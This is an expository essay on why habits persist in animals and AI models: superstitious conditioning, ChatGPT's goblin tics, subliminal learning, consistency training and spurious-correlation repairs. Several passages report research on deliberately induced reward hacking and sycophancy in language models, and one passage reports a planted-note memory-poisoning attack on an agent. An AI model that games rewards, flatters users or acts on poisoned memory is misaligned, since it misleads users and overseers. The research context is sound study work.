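A habit often persists after its cause is removed. Skinner's hopping bird made more than 10,000 responses after the feeding stopped, and Tülu 3's habits survived a stage of reinforcement learning that should have penalised some of them. A habit can survive for reasons unconnected with its origin, so explaining how it arose is not enough to explain why it lasts. It may do too little harm for training to correct it, or another learner may copy it before it fades.

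### Habits that cost almost nothing

Take the earlier system with two actions, and let action A be an answer with a needless phrase and action B the same answer without it. B earns a reward of 1 and A earns 1 − c, where c is whatever the phrase costs. If p is the probability of A, the average update to its logit is

expected change in θ = −step size × c × p × (1 − p)

If the phrase carries no penalty, c is zero and training makes it neither more nor less common on average, as with the needless web searches. This is true whether the phrase became common through an accident, a bias or the training data.

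A small cost does eventually remove the phrase, but the factor p × (1 − p) slows this down when the phrase is already very common. The system then rarely writes an answer without the phrase, so it has little to compare the others with. With a step size of 1, and ignoring random variation, it would take roughly this many updates to bring the phrase down to 10% of answers:

| Answers with the phrase at the start | Phrase costs the whole reward | Phrase costs 1% of the reward |
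|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 2,700 |
| 99% | 120 | 12,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,030 | 103,000 |

If a model initially uses a phrase 99% of the time, 1,000 training updates would easily eliminate the phrase when it greatly lowers the reward, but would hardly change how often the model uses it when it lowers the reward by only 1%.

A language model is more complicated than this, because updates meant for other behaviour also change how often it uses the phrase. That may be why Tülu 3's habits sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened in later training. After training ends, a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed, so a user's complaint about the phrase doesn't change them. At best, it influences the next round of training.

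### When the learner never tries the alternative

A learner that reasons carefully about causes can also keep a false belief forever. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) describe an agent that is unsure which causal model is true. In each round, it picks the action with the highest expected value, counting both the immediate payoff and the value of anything it might learn, and then updates its beliefs. They call beliefs and an action a steady state if the action is best given the beliefs and its results never change those beliefs.

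Their example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn, convinced that the sun would not rise otherwise. On a morning with the ritual, the tribe's model and the true one both predict a sunrise. Only a morning without the ritual could tell them apart, and the tribe never risks one. The false belief survives on three conditions:

1. The agent is certain of the wrong model.
2. The action it chooses looks the same under the wrong model and the true one.
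3. It sees no value in exploring, which here follows from its certainty.

The second condition fails in their other example, a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. He was just as sure of a wrong model, but the bounty exposed the error because people bred cobras for the money, some escaped, and the number of snakes rose.

The tribe doesn't actually need to be certain. Suppose a sunrise is worth 10 and the ritual costs 1, which matches the payoffs Halpern and colleagues use, and the tribe gives a probability of ε to the ritual being useless. Skipping it once would settle the question, but the tribe might lose a day of sun worth 9 for the chance to save 1 on every later day. Skipping pays only if

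ε > 9 / (10 + δ/(1 − δ))

where δ is the weight of tomorrow's payoff relative to today's. With δ at 0.99, the threshold is about 8.3%. A tribe with a 5% doubt would therefore continue the ritual indefinitely and keep exactly the same doubt.

Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent in a world without randomness always reaches a steady state, provided that the true model is among those it could fall back on. This is because the number of possible models is finite and every change of belief eliminates at least one. The proof does not guarantee that the surviving belief is right.

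When outcomes are random, the agent may never settle on one action. Suppose it can choose right or left, and each gives a reward half the time. It considers only two models, one in which right gives a reward 75% of the time and left 50%, and one with these figures reversed. If it keeps choosing right, it is rewarded half the time, as the second model predicts. Ten tries with five rewards multiply the odds in favour of the second model by (4/3)⁵, or about 4.2. Eventually the agent switches to left, and the evidence starts to favour the first model. It keeps switching forever because neither model is true and no result can rule out both.

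An agent could allow for the possibility that all its models are wrong. Halpern and colleagues add this by giving the agent an estimate of how valuable a surprise would be. They note, however, that exploring for surprises becomes attractive only when the familiar options yield low rewards, so an agent that is content with its results has little reason to start.

### Rewards that come only some of the time

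Psychologists call the decline of a behaviour after its rewards stop extinction. It is usually slower if the animal was rewarded only some of the time beforehand, which is hard to explain if rewards simply strengthen a behaviour. Suppose a habit's strength is a running estimate of its reward, and each unrewarded attempt lowers the estimate by 10%. A habit that was always rewarded starts at 1 and takes 22 attempts to fall to 0.1. A habit rewarded half the time starts at 0.5 and takes only 16, so it should disappear sooner.

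The more plausible explanation is that an animal used to irregular rewards takes longer to notice that they have ended. If each attempt used to earn a reward with probability q, the chance of n failures in a row was (1 − q)ⁿ. The table gives the number of failures needed to bring that chance below 5%.

| Earlier chance of a reward | Failures needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
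| 1% | 299 |

Superstitious behaviour is rewarded intermittently almost by definition, since the reward arrives regardless of the behaviour. But intermittent reward can justify only so much persistence. 10,000 failures would be unremarkable only if about one attempt in 3,300 had previously come just before food.

Extinction works differently in the reinforcement learning of language models. If every answer earns zero reward, the model doesn't change, as in the runs where Shao and colleagues rewarded none of Qwen's answers. Withdrawing a reward can therefore stop a habit from growing without making it fade. To weaken the habit, training has to score answers without it higher than answers with it.

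### How the goblins spread

ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins after OpenAI had found and removed the cause. The first clear sign of the habit came in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. The company found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed.

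GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in mentions of goblins, this time concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this personality, which instructed ChatGPT to be a playful mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so goblins were about 78 times as common per response with it as without it. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users had reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

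The playful instructions alone explain some of this. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning answers that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account mentions only a reward signal.

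Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. We would expect this if training had raised the logit of "goblin" equally in every context. Raising a rare word's logit by 1 makes the word about 2.7 times as frequent, whether it started at one answer in a hundred or one in ten thousand. If the model had tied goblins to the Nerdy instructions, their frequency elsewhere should have stayed about the same. The similar increase is good evidence that the habit transferred, although some other change during the same training could have raised both rates.

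OpenAI then proposes a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more frequent in the model's answers, some of these answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on them made goblins more frequent again. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

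In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI resorted to an instruction for Codex, its coding tool. The instruction forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

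OpenAI measured some of these steps and inferred others:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mentions rose and clustered in the Nerdy personality | Measured in ChatGPT's responses |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Measured by comparing answers to the same tasks |
| This reward caused the rise | Inferred; OpenAI reports no training run without it |
| The habit transferred to other responses | Inferred from a measured parallel rise |
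| Reused answers passed the habit to GPT-5.5 | Inferred; OpenAI found examples but gives no count |

The last step is the weakest. OpenAI could have tested it by deleting the creature words and retraining the model, as Murray and colleagues did with Tülu 3's "I hope it is correct". GPT-5.5 might also have acquired the habit directly from the faulty reward, since its training began before OpenAI found the cause.

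It is hard to tell whether the filtering worked in later models. Wu, Li and colleagues reviewed the evidence on current models from eight developers up to 1 October 2026 in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), and found few comparable measurements for the newest ones. The user reports they describe for GPT-6 Astra concern dense wording and repeated explanations. They also recommend counting how often an expression appears separately from how often it is out of place, which would distinguish legitimate mentions of frogs from misplaced ones. Counts would also need exact dates, because developers sometimes replace a model without changing its name, as Xiaomi did with MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 25 September 2026 to reduce repeated tool calls.

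### When learners copy each other

How long a habit can survive in a loop like OpenAI's depends on two quantities. Let r be the share of a model's answers that contain a goblin, and m the share of the next model's training examples that the old model wrote. Let s be how much more likely developers are to select an answer with a goblin than one without. If the other examples contain no goblins and the new model reproduces the rate in its examples, then for a rare habit

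next r ≈ m × s × r

If half the examples come from the old model and goblins don't affect which answers are selected, the habit halves with each generation. To keep it steady, answers with goblins would have to be twice as likely to be selected. If all the examples come from the old model, the habit persists without any such preference, and it would grow from 1% to about 6% in ten generations if answers with goblins were 1.2 times as likely to be selected. OpenAI hasn't published the share of examples that came from the old model or the strength of the preference, so its account doesn't establish whether the loop could have sustained the goblins without the original reward.

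*Behavior and illusions* (Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues, 2018) used a similar chain in an experiment with 38 people, who clicked a coloured rectangle on a screen. When the rectangle was one colour, points arrived at irregular times whatever the participant did, and when it was the other colour, no points came. Ten participants worked alone for three sessions of about six and a half minutes. Their median rate of clicking fell by about a third from the first session to the third, and their median rating of their own control fell from 5 out of 10 to 0.

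The other 28 worked in four chains. Each chain began with a research assistant who clicked only when points were coming, as if clicking produced them. The first participant watched the assistant and then took over while the second watched, and so on. The clicking did not fade along the chains, and participants later in a chain tended to click faster (a correlation of 0.70 in two chains and 0.63 in the other two).

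In two chains the colours kept their meaning, and 11 of the 12 participants copied the assistant's pattern exactly. In the other two the researchers swapped the colours at every change of participant, and people clicked during both colours. Participants in the chains with constant colours rated their control higher than people in their first session alone. Those in the chains with swapped colours did not rate their control detectably higher, but they still clicked more. A habit can evidently pass from one person to the next without a stronger belief that it works.

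The comparison between fading and persistence is imperfect because people in the chains worked for only one session of three to six minutes and left before their clicking had much time to decline. Benvenuti and colleagues also varied the length of the periods and whether participants passed on instructions, without separating these effects. But the short sessions help a chain preserve a habit, since each newcomer begins with a fresh example to copy and leaves before experience can correct the habit. A developer who trains a new model on an old one's answers may produce the same result.

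### Traits in unrelated data

Removing references to a trait from training data may not stop the trait from passing to the next model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a "student" model on the numbers, but the student still acquired the preference. They did not see this when the teacher and student had different base models, so shared starting weights seem to be an important condition.

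A network with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Let

number output = w₁ + w₂

owl preference = w₂

Both models start with weights of zero. Training the teacher to like owls raises its w₂ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student is trained only to match that number output. Gradient descent raises both of its weights equally, to 0.5 each, so the student gets half the teacher's preference without training on owls. A student that started with w₁ at 1 and w₂ at 0 would already match the teacher's number output, so training would not change its weights.

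Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version for a sufficiently small training step. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any inputs can't move the student away from the teacher's trait, though it may not move the student noticeably closer. Africa and Mani (2026) tried to include the effect in their experiments for *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, but gave up because they could not induce it reliably across models and datasets. For the goblins, the risk would depend partly on whether a new model starts from the same weights as the model that wrote its examples.

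### Training a model to agree with itself

Africa and Mani mainly studied consistency training, a family of methods that train a model to give similar answers when the wording, format or sampling changes. Developers like these methods because they need few or no human labels. The model can supply its own training examples, but training on them can also reinforce its faults.

They tested seven such methods on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned a model to give it a known fault. In most runs, they then used one of the consistency methods to generate the faulty model's answers to new prompts, and trained the model on those answers. Finally, they compared how often the fault appeared before and after consistency training.

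| Fault | Runs in which it became less frequent |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour after narrow training) | 72% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | 50% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) | 25% |

(The group sizes behind these figures add up to 682, although the paper gives a total of 602 runs.)

To test a spurious correlation, models were trained to rate restaurant reviews using examples in which the word "ambiance" appeared with scores of 3 or 4, and the test reversed this link. Consistency training was as likely to make the problem worse as better. This makes sense, because a model that relies on "ambiance" can do so in every format and every sample, so agreement between its answers doesn't show that they are right. Individual runs still changed. One method raised the error by 9.5 points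 on average and another lowered it by 13.2, but neither result was statistically reliable.

The sycophancy in this experiment also began as a shortcut. The models learned from arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct, so the examples fit both "check the answer and confirm it" and "confirm whatever the user proposes". Consistency training therefore strengthened one shortcut but had no systematic effect on the other shortcut.

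In a control experiment, the researchers trained the models on one answer per prompt, with no selection or revision, and sycophancy fell by 0.7 points. It rose by 4.2 points when the model picked whichever of three answers it had assigned the highest probability, and by 7.8 when it revised a draft. These results fit the formula for copying, in which reuse preserves a habit and selection makes it grow. However, training on single, unselected answers reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, so reuse doesn't always preserve a habit. Africa and Mani think the difference depends on how uniform the fault is, since the sycophantic answers followed a fixed template while the reward hacking took many forms.

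The increase in sycophancy depended on earlier training, averaging 19.8 points in the base Llama models but close to zero in the versions Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Researchers also introduced all the faults deliberately, and faults that develop during ordinary training may be more or less stable.

### Associations stored in memory

An agent that keeps notes on its earlier tasks can retain a false association without any change to its weights. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that does household chores in a simulation. When the task is to heat something, the agent retrieves notes that mention a microwave, and the right action is to go to the microwave. The type of task explains both the notes and the action, but the agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever its notes mention one. It also records what it does next in its memory, so acting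 on the association creates further evidence for it.

The researchers tested four memory systems with three language models on household chores, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. They looked for three kinds of spurious association. Two come from a common cause, such as the type of task, which the agent's records may or may not contain. The third arises when the rule for saving notes makes unrelated things appear together. The table below gives the results for household chores with the model Qwen3.6-27B, and its last three columns show how often the agent's reasoning followed the spurious pattern.

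| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause | Selective saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

All four memory systems made the agent more accurate but also more prone to spurious reasoning. Part of the increase in spurious reasoning is built into the comparison, because an agent without a memory can't retrieve a misleading note, so comparing the systems with each other is more informative. AriGraph had the highest accuracy and the highest rates of all three errors, perhaps because a system that is good at finding related notes also finds the misleading ones. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the error rates, since A-Mem was the second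 most accurate and had the fewest errors.

One misleading note could also affect several later decisions. Accuracy fell after the agent retrieved the note and sometimes partly recovered, though the pattern varied with the task and the memory system. Because the note stays in storage, the agent can retrieve it again long after the original task ends.

*The Trap of Trajectory* proposes a correction called CAMEL, which works on the lists of numbers that represent the agent's notes. When the agent saves a note, CAMEL subtracts the average of all notes from the same step, which removes whatever they share because of the situation. When the agent searches its memory, CAMEL ranks notes lower if their relevance depends on these shared features. With G-Memory and a Llama 4 model, this reduced the three error rates on household chores from 41.9% to 22.9%, from 57.6% to 38.3%, and from 34.2% to 15.8%.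 Accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 83.4% to 91.0%. In tests on A-Mem with planted notes, the most damaging attack spread a false association thinly over many steps, so no single step's average contained enough of it to subtract.

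## Is the right feature missing or outweighed? What repairs show

A network that labels a cow on sand as a camel may never have learned what a cow looks like, or it may have learned this but give more weight to the sand. Both faults produce the same wrong answer, but the second is much easier to repair. In the earlier calculation of gradient starvation, the core feature had a small but nonzero weight, which suggests that the second fault may be common.

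### Refitting the last layer

Most of the layers in an image classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers that describe its features. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each possible answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this structure to find out which fault a network had:

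1. Train the network in the ordinary way, on data with the spurious correlation.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others, so that they can't change any further.
3. Collect a small set of other pictures in which every combination of animal and background is equally common.
4. Fit a new last layer to these pictures.
5. Compare the worst-group accuracy before and after.

The frozen layers learn nothing new in step 4, so any improvement has to come from features that the network already had. Suppose these layers give each picture two numbers, one for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land) and one for the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird), and the original last layer computes

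score = 3 × background + 1 × bird

where a positive score means "waterbird". A waterbird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, so the network gets it wrong. In the balanced set the background doesn't help to predict the answer, so the new last layer gives it a weight near zero and relies on the bird. If the frozen layers had never learned to tell the birds apart, the second number would be useless and the new layer would be right only about half the time.

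On Waterbirds, the new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps with most pictures.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. In its worst group, the network was right only 38.4% of the time on ordinary test pictures, but 94% of the time when the birds appeared on plain grey. A network trained on balanced backgrounds reached 94.7% on the grey pictures, so the shortcut had hardly affected the first network's ability to recognise birds. The output scores for a whole picture were also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the formula above.

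Other researchers later reported gains even when the data for the new last layer was as unbalanced as the original training data, which this account can't explain. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the minority groups in both stages, from 5% of the size of the majority groups to equal size. The new layer did clearly better than ordinary training only when its data was better balanced than the original data. They conclude that the earlier gains came mostly from hidden balancing, for instance from a loss that gave extra weight to examples that were difficult for the first network. On MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

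### Where the core feature came from

The Waterbirds result is less informative than it looks, because the networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted a new last layer for Waterbirds to a network trained only on ImageNet. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 92.9% for a network that had also trained on Waterbirds in full. Most of the ability to recognise birds therefore came from ImageNet training. Networks that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds even with a new last layer.

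Kirichenko and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained small networks from scratch on pictures like the pairs of digits and photographs described earlier. The top half of each picture showed a zero or a one. The bottom half, the core feature, showed another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the top half predicted the answer perfectly in training, the networks scored 0% in the worst group, as if they had learned nothing about the bottom half. A new last layer still achieved high accuracy on the digits and clothing, but not on the cars and trucks, which are much harder to recognise than a zero or a one. When 1% of the training pictures broke the pattern, a new last layer worked well on the cars and trucks too.

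A core feature can therefore be largely missing from a network, or present but so outweighed that the network's answers show no trace of it. Theorists have begun to work out when each happens. *Freeze then Train* (2022) proves for a simple two-layer network that ordinary training is guaranteed to learn the core feature well enough for this repair only if that feature is less noisy than the incidental one. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) describes a different two-layer network in which ordinary training fails to learn the core feature. Hill and colleagues consider the general question of why networks learn both kinds of feature still open.

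If a new last layer doesn't help, the core feature may still be present in an earlier layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets by fitting a new classifier to features from all the layers.

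### Weighting the worst group, or the first model's errors

Two older repairs retrain the whole network. Sagawa and colleagues tested one of them, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), on Waterbirds. It minimises the highest average loss of any group, rather than the average loss over all examples.

In the earlier example, where shape is unclear in 10% of the pictures in every group, ordinary training would select the background rule because its average error is 5%, compared with 10% for the shape rule. Group DRO would select the shape rule because its worst-group error is 10%, compared with 100% for the background rule.

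Group DRO requires developers to know the incidental feature and have a group label for every training example. It also works badly if the network can memorise its training data, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group and there is no worst group left to improve. In recognising blond hair, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% under standard settings. When Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation by adding a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

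Group labels are expensive, so Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, tried to avoid using them during training. They trained a first model briefly, then trained a second model on data with extra copies of the training examples the first got wrong. If the first model has learned the background rule for cows and camels, it gets 50 of the 1,000 pictures wrong. If each of those 50 appears 19 times in the second model's training data, the background is right for 950 examples and wrong for 950, so it no longer helps distinguish cows from camels.

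This method relies on the first model's errors being mostly minority examples. Mislabelled or blurred pictures would also receive extra weight, and a first model trained for too long might make no errors. Liu and colleagues also needed group labels on a small validation set to choose how long the first stage should run and how many copies to make. On average over four datasets, their method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO.

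Kirichenko and colleagues compared the methods on the same four datasets. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

| Task (incidental feature) | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 46.9% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MNLI (negation words) | 65.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
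| Toxic comments (mention of a social group) | 55.6% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

The comparison slightly favours last-layer retraining because it fits weights on the group-labelled validation data, while group DRO and Just Train Twice use that data only to choose settings. The figures are also dated, since Izmailov and colleagues reached 97.2% on Waterbirds within months by refitting the last layer of a stronger network.

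Izmailov and colleagues also asked why group DRO works. On Waterbirds it scored 90.6% in their tests, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After they refitted the last layer of both networks, the group DRO network scored 90.0% and the ordinary one scored 91.1%. If group DRO had produced better features for recognizing birds, it should have kept its lead. It seems to have produced much the same features and weighted them better, which is further evidence that the core feature had been outweighed in ordinary training.

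### When nobody knows the shortcut

All these methods require someone to know the incidental feature, at least for the validation data. Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, tries to identify it first. It was used in the earlier comparison of BERT and RoBERTa, where a language model proposed patterns as small programs and edited texts showed which patterns each classifier used. Several safeguards make the result more reliable. The language model that proposes the patterns isn't given the correct labels. Before any editing, the researchers test the classifier on texts that contain a pattern but whose correct label differs from the one that usually goes with it. They drop the pattern unless the classifier still tends to choose the usual label. After each edit, the pattern's program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.

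The researchers checked the method on film reviews. The statistical search found many words linked with positive or negative reviews, but the edits did not reliably change the classifier's predictions for any of the 13 patterns the researchers could test across two datasets. This is the right result, since such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect, and the edits left that sentiment in place. The check used only one model and one random seed. In a manual review of 100 edits to sentence pairs, 94 left the right answer unchanged.

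The programs can also supply the group labels for a repair. For toxic comments, the method found patterns covering six of the eight social groups that human annotators had labelled, missing only "male" and "female". Retraining the last layer with these patterns raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%, similar to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with human labels.

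The same repair lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy on sentence pairs by 3.4 points without making it more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava think a new last layer can't correct patterns of sentence structure that are spread over three possible answers. The gain on MNLI in the table above seems to conflict with this. But Kirichenko and colleagues balanced their data only for negation words, while Ravuru and Srivastava balanced theirs for several patterns at once, which may have been more than a single layer could correct.

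Another repair did better on sentence pairs. It trains a small model on the shortcuts alone, then trains the main model with less weight on the examples the small model gets right. On a test designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, it raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

UNMASK can find only patterns that fit into a short program. It would probably detect a habit triggered by the word "elucidate", but not one triggered by a sarcastic tone.

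### Removed or only suppressed?

A developer can also leave an association in place and block its effects. OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins didn't change the model's weights, and neither would a filter that deleted the word from finished answers. Suppression is quick and may be all that users need. But the behavior can return wherever the instruction is missing, including in answers that a developer collects to train the next model.

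A developer can tell whether a repair removed an association or only suppressed it by withdrawing the instruction or filter and repeating the counterfactual test. Suppose the web-index label triggers needless searches about 40% of the time, and an instruction lowers that rate to 3%. If the rate returns to about 40% without the instruction, the instruction only suppressed the association. If the developer instead retrains the model and the rate stays near 3% with no instruction, the training removed the association, at least for prompts like the ones tested.

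By this standard, deleting "I hope it is correct" from Tülu 3's training examples removed the habit. Penalising needless tool calls during training also seems to have removed the habit of making them on mathematics problems, because the model hardly ever searched needlessly afterwards.

Last-layer retraining passes the test too, although information about the background remains in the frozen layers. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a last layer to identify the background instead of the bird, its accuracy was about 91% in its worst group. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that networks keep incidental features even after learning the core feature well. Refitting the last layer on unbalanced data could therefore bring the shortcut back.

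Removing the shortcut information itself is possible but can greatly reduce accuracy. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions in BERT's internal representations that correspond to the shortcuts, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points. A network may need the same information for legitimate purposes, and it is often enough to stop the last layer from relying on it as a shortcut.

### Teaching teenagers about the untreated patients

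The nearest human equivalent of these repairs is a course in avoiding causal illusions. Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, tested an 80-minute workshop on secondary school students averaging about 14 and a half years old.

The experimenters began the workshop by attaching a small piece of ferrite to each student's wrist and falsely claiming that it improved mental and physical abilities. The students solved puzzles while wearing it, with nothing to compare their performance to. They then did physical exercises first without the ferrite and then with it, so practice alone could have improved the second attempt. Afterwards the experimenters explained that a high recovery rate among people who take a remedy doesn't show that the remedy works unless we know how many recover without it. They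 then revealed that the ferrite was useless.

To measure the effect, they gave the students a computer task. For each of 40 imaginary patients, a student decided whether to give a medicine and then saw whether the patient recovered. One medicine was useless, since 75% of patients recovered with or without it. Another worked, raising the recovery rate from 12.5% to 75%. The 31 students in the experimental group did the task after the workshop, and the 29 in the control group did it before.

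| | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the useless medicine (0 to 100) | 61.7 | 30.6 |
| Rating of the effective medicine (0 to 100) | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| Share of patients given the useless medicine | 75% | 56% |

Ratings of the useless medicine were half as high after the workshop, while ratings of the effective one hardly changed. If the ferrite trick had only made the students more suspicious, both ratings should have fallen. However, the students still rated the useless medicine at about 30 on average. They also took the test straight after the workshop, so we don't know how long the improvement lasted.

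The third row helps explain the result. Students in the control group left about 10 of 40 patients untreated, while those who had attended the workshop left about 18. The workshop students therefore saw more patients recover without the medicine. A statistical analysis suggests that this accounted for a little under half of the effect on the ratings. The rest may have come from their paying more attention to the untreated patients they did see.

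Cows on sand, like untreated patients who recover, show the outcome without its supposed cause, so adding such minority examples to a training set should help a classifier in much the same way. Román Jaimes trained his model further on pairs of original and edited sentences of the kind described earlier. Across these pairs, phrases such as "nobody is" do not predict the answer. He mixed in an equal number of ordinary examples so that the model would not forget what it had learned. Afterward, the model got both versions right in 81.0% of pairs, up from 63.5%, and its ordinary accuracy fell by only one point, to 88.4%. The training and test pairs came from the same editing procedure, so the model may do less well on other kinds of counterexamples.

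Looking at more untreated patients made it easier for students to see that the medicine's contingency was already zero. A developer who adds cows on sand and camels on grass changes the contingency itself, lowering it from 0.90 in the original table. Students can also look for the missing cases once they understand why those cases matter, but an ordinary classifier learns only from the examples it receives.

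### When repairs fail

A new last layer cannot help if the network never learned the core feature, as with the cars and trucks. The repair can also work only partly. Image networks often classify objects more by texture than by shape. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to one such network using pictures without the usual textures, then tested it on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained from the start on the pictures without the usual textures reached 81.4%, so the new last layer did not make up for what the first network had failed to learn about shape.

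A second shortcut can also replace the first. Suppose 90% of the cows in the training pictures wear ear tags and 90% of the camels don't, whatever the background. Balancing the data by background makes the grass useless as a clue but leaves the tags as useful as before. A network that switched to the tags would be right 90% of the time in every combination of animal and background. Its worst-group accuracy would have risen from 0% to 90%, and the developer might conclude that it now recognised cows. Only testing it with and without the tags, or grouping the test pictures by tag, would reveal the new shortcut.

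A repair can also trade one kind of error for another. To detect toxic comments, Ravuru and Srivastava tried two versions of the repair that gives less weight to easy examples, one using UNMASK's patterns and the other a list of insults. For all eight social groups, the UNMASK version was more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones. It had weakened the learned link between mentioning a group and being toxic, so it wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more abuse of the same groups.

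## Is a model's fixation a superstition in the animal sense?

Researchers have used "superstition" for the habits of both pigeons and neural networks. Strictly, a behaviour is superstitious if the learner keeps it up even though it has no effect on the reward that follows. A chatbot's fixation on goblins may look superstitious to a user, but so does a lot of behaviour that training did reward.

### One learning rule for pigeons and networks

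*Superstition in Artificial Neural Networks* (Burgos, 2011) defines superstition as a lasting change in a behaviour that isn't required for the reward, and reports reproducing it in small simulated networks. Its first premise is that a single mechanism underlies both Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another, and operant conditioning, in which rewards change what the animal does. Its second is that this mechanism doesn't depend on whether the behaviour produced the reward. If both are true, the mechanism that explains ordinary conditioning also explains superstition.

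*Misbehavior in a Neural Network Model* (Burgos, 2015) describes the principle that, in such networks, all the cues present when food arrives come to control all the responses under way at that moment. A signal modelled on the brain's dopamine system measures the discrepancy between successive moments and reaches many connections at once. The larger the discrepancy, the more it strengthens those connections.

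In the first two simulations, every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer. Both networks became superstitious across their whole repertoire, whereas most of Skinner's birds developed one particular habit. A third network, with only some of the connections, developed a more specific superstition. Burgos thought that responses that inhibit each other might have a similar effect. The simulations show that accidental reward can be enough to produce a superstition, but the learner's own wiring determined how specific it was.

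Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, makes a broader case without discussing superstition. Associationism is the view that brains learn by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. Rothschild's argument has three steps:

1. Most successful AI systems learn by comparing their outputs with targets. A language model predicts a hidden word, an image generator predicts the noise that a program has added to a picture, and a game-playing system predicts how promising a position will prove.
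2. In each case, training makes small adjustments that reduce the error. Associationists had long claimed that one gradual, error-driven process could serve many kinds of learning.
3. The resulting systems can do things that critics thought such a process could never achieve.

Rothschild concludes that these systems support a modest associationism if they are good models of human learning, but he leaves open whether they are. He also points out that their success depends on architectures no associationist imagined, and that associationist training produces systems that are not themselves associationist. A trained model working through a problem may be doing something quite unlike conditioning.

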